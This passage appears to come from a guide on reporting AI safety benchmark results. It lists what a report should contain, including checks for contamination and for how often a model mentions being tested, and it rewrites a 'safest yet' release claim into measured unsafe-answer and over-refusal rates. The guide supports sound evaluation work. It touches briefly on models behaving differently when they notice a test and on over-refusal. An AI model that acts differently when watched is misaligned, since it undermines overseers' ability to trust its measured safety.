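Many evaluators leave out information that readers need for these uses. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A usable report needs the following, most of which fits on two pages with the data in separate files.

| Item | What to write |
|---|---|
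| Checkpoint | Exact name, precision, file hashes, date received, and whether the public files match |
| Settings | Chat template, system prompt, reasoning mode, sampling, length limit, serving software, hardware and any filters |
| Versions | Benchmark release, dataset revision, code version and dates of the runs |
| Judge validation | Judge, rubric and threshold; number of human labels; error rates for each model |
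| Results and intervals | Unsafe-response and over-refusal rates, prompts, runs, 95% intervals and planned comparisons |
| Missing answers | Number and cause for each model, and the range of scores they allow |
| Contamination and test awareness | Searches of training data, results on fresh prompts, and how often the model mentioned a test |
| Access terms | Who hosted the model, how long access lasted, and the developer's rights to review or redact |
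| Funding | Who paid, who supplied computing, and any stake in the models, benchmark or judge |
| Untested harms | Subjects, languages, conversations, agent tasks and modified copies that the tests left out |

Reports should list missing answers separately because the way they are counted can change the size of a finding. On multiple-choice questions in Gringras's study, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 14.7 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe and by 10.7 points if they were excluded.

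The report should also link to the saved answers and scores. Anzen Research published all its logs and settings, so others can check its warning about provider filters. An evaluator who can't publish dangerous answers can still publish the verdict for each prompt and share the answers with trusted reviewers.

The headline then has to match the evidence. Suppose a developer proposes this one:

> Our new open-weight family is our safest yet and ready for release.

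The evaluator tested the medium model and its predecessor on the same 500 harmful requests. Unsafe answers fell from 60 to 35, with 40 prompts improving and 15 getting worse. Refusals of 500 harmless requests rose from 40 to 45, with 20 new refusals and 15 that disappeared. People checked the judge on both models and found similar, low error rates. A supported version would be:

> With reasoning on and no outside filter, the new medium model at 16-bit precision gave unsafe answers to 7% of 500 harmful English requests, compared with 12% for its predecessor (a fall of 5 points, 95% interval 2.1 to 7.9). It refused 9% of 500 harmless requests, compared with 8% for the predecessor (a rise of 1 point, 95% interval −1.3 to 3.3). These results do not cover the other models in the family, longer conversations, agent tasks, other languages or modified copies.

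The revised claim covers one model instead of the "family" because the evaluator tested only one. It replaces "safest" with two measured rates, and the second interval is consistent with a rise in over-refusal of up to about three points. It omits "ready for release" because the test did not measure what the model could help someone do once its refusals were removed.
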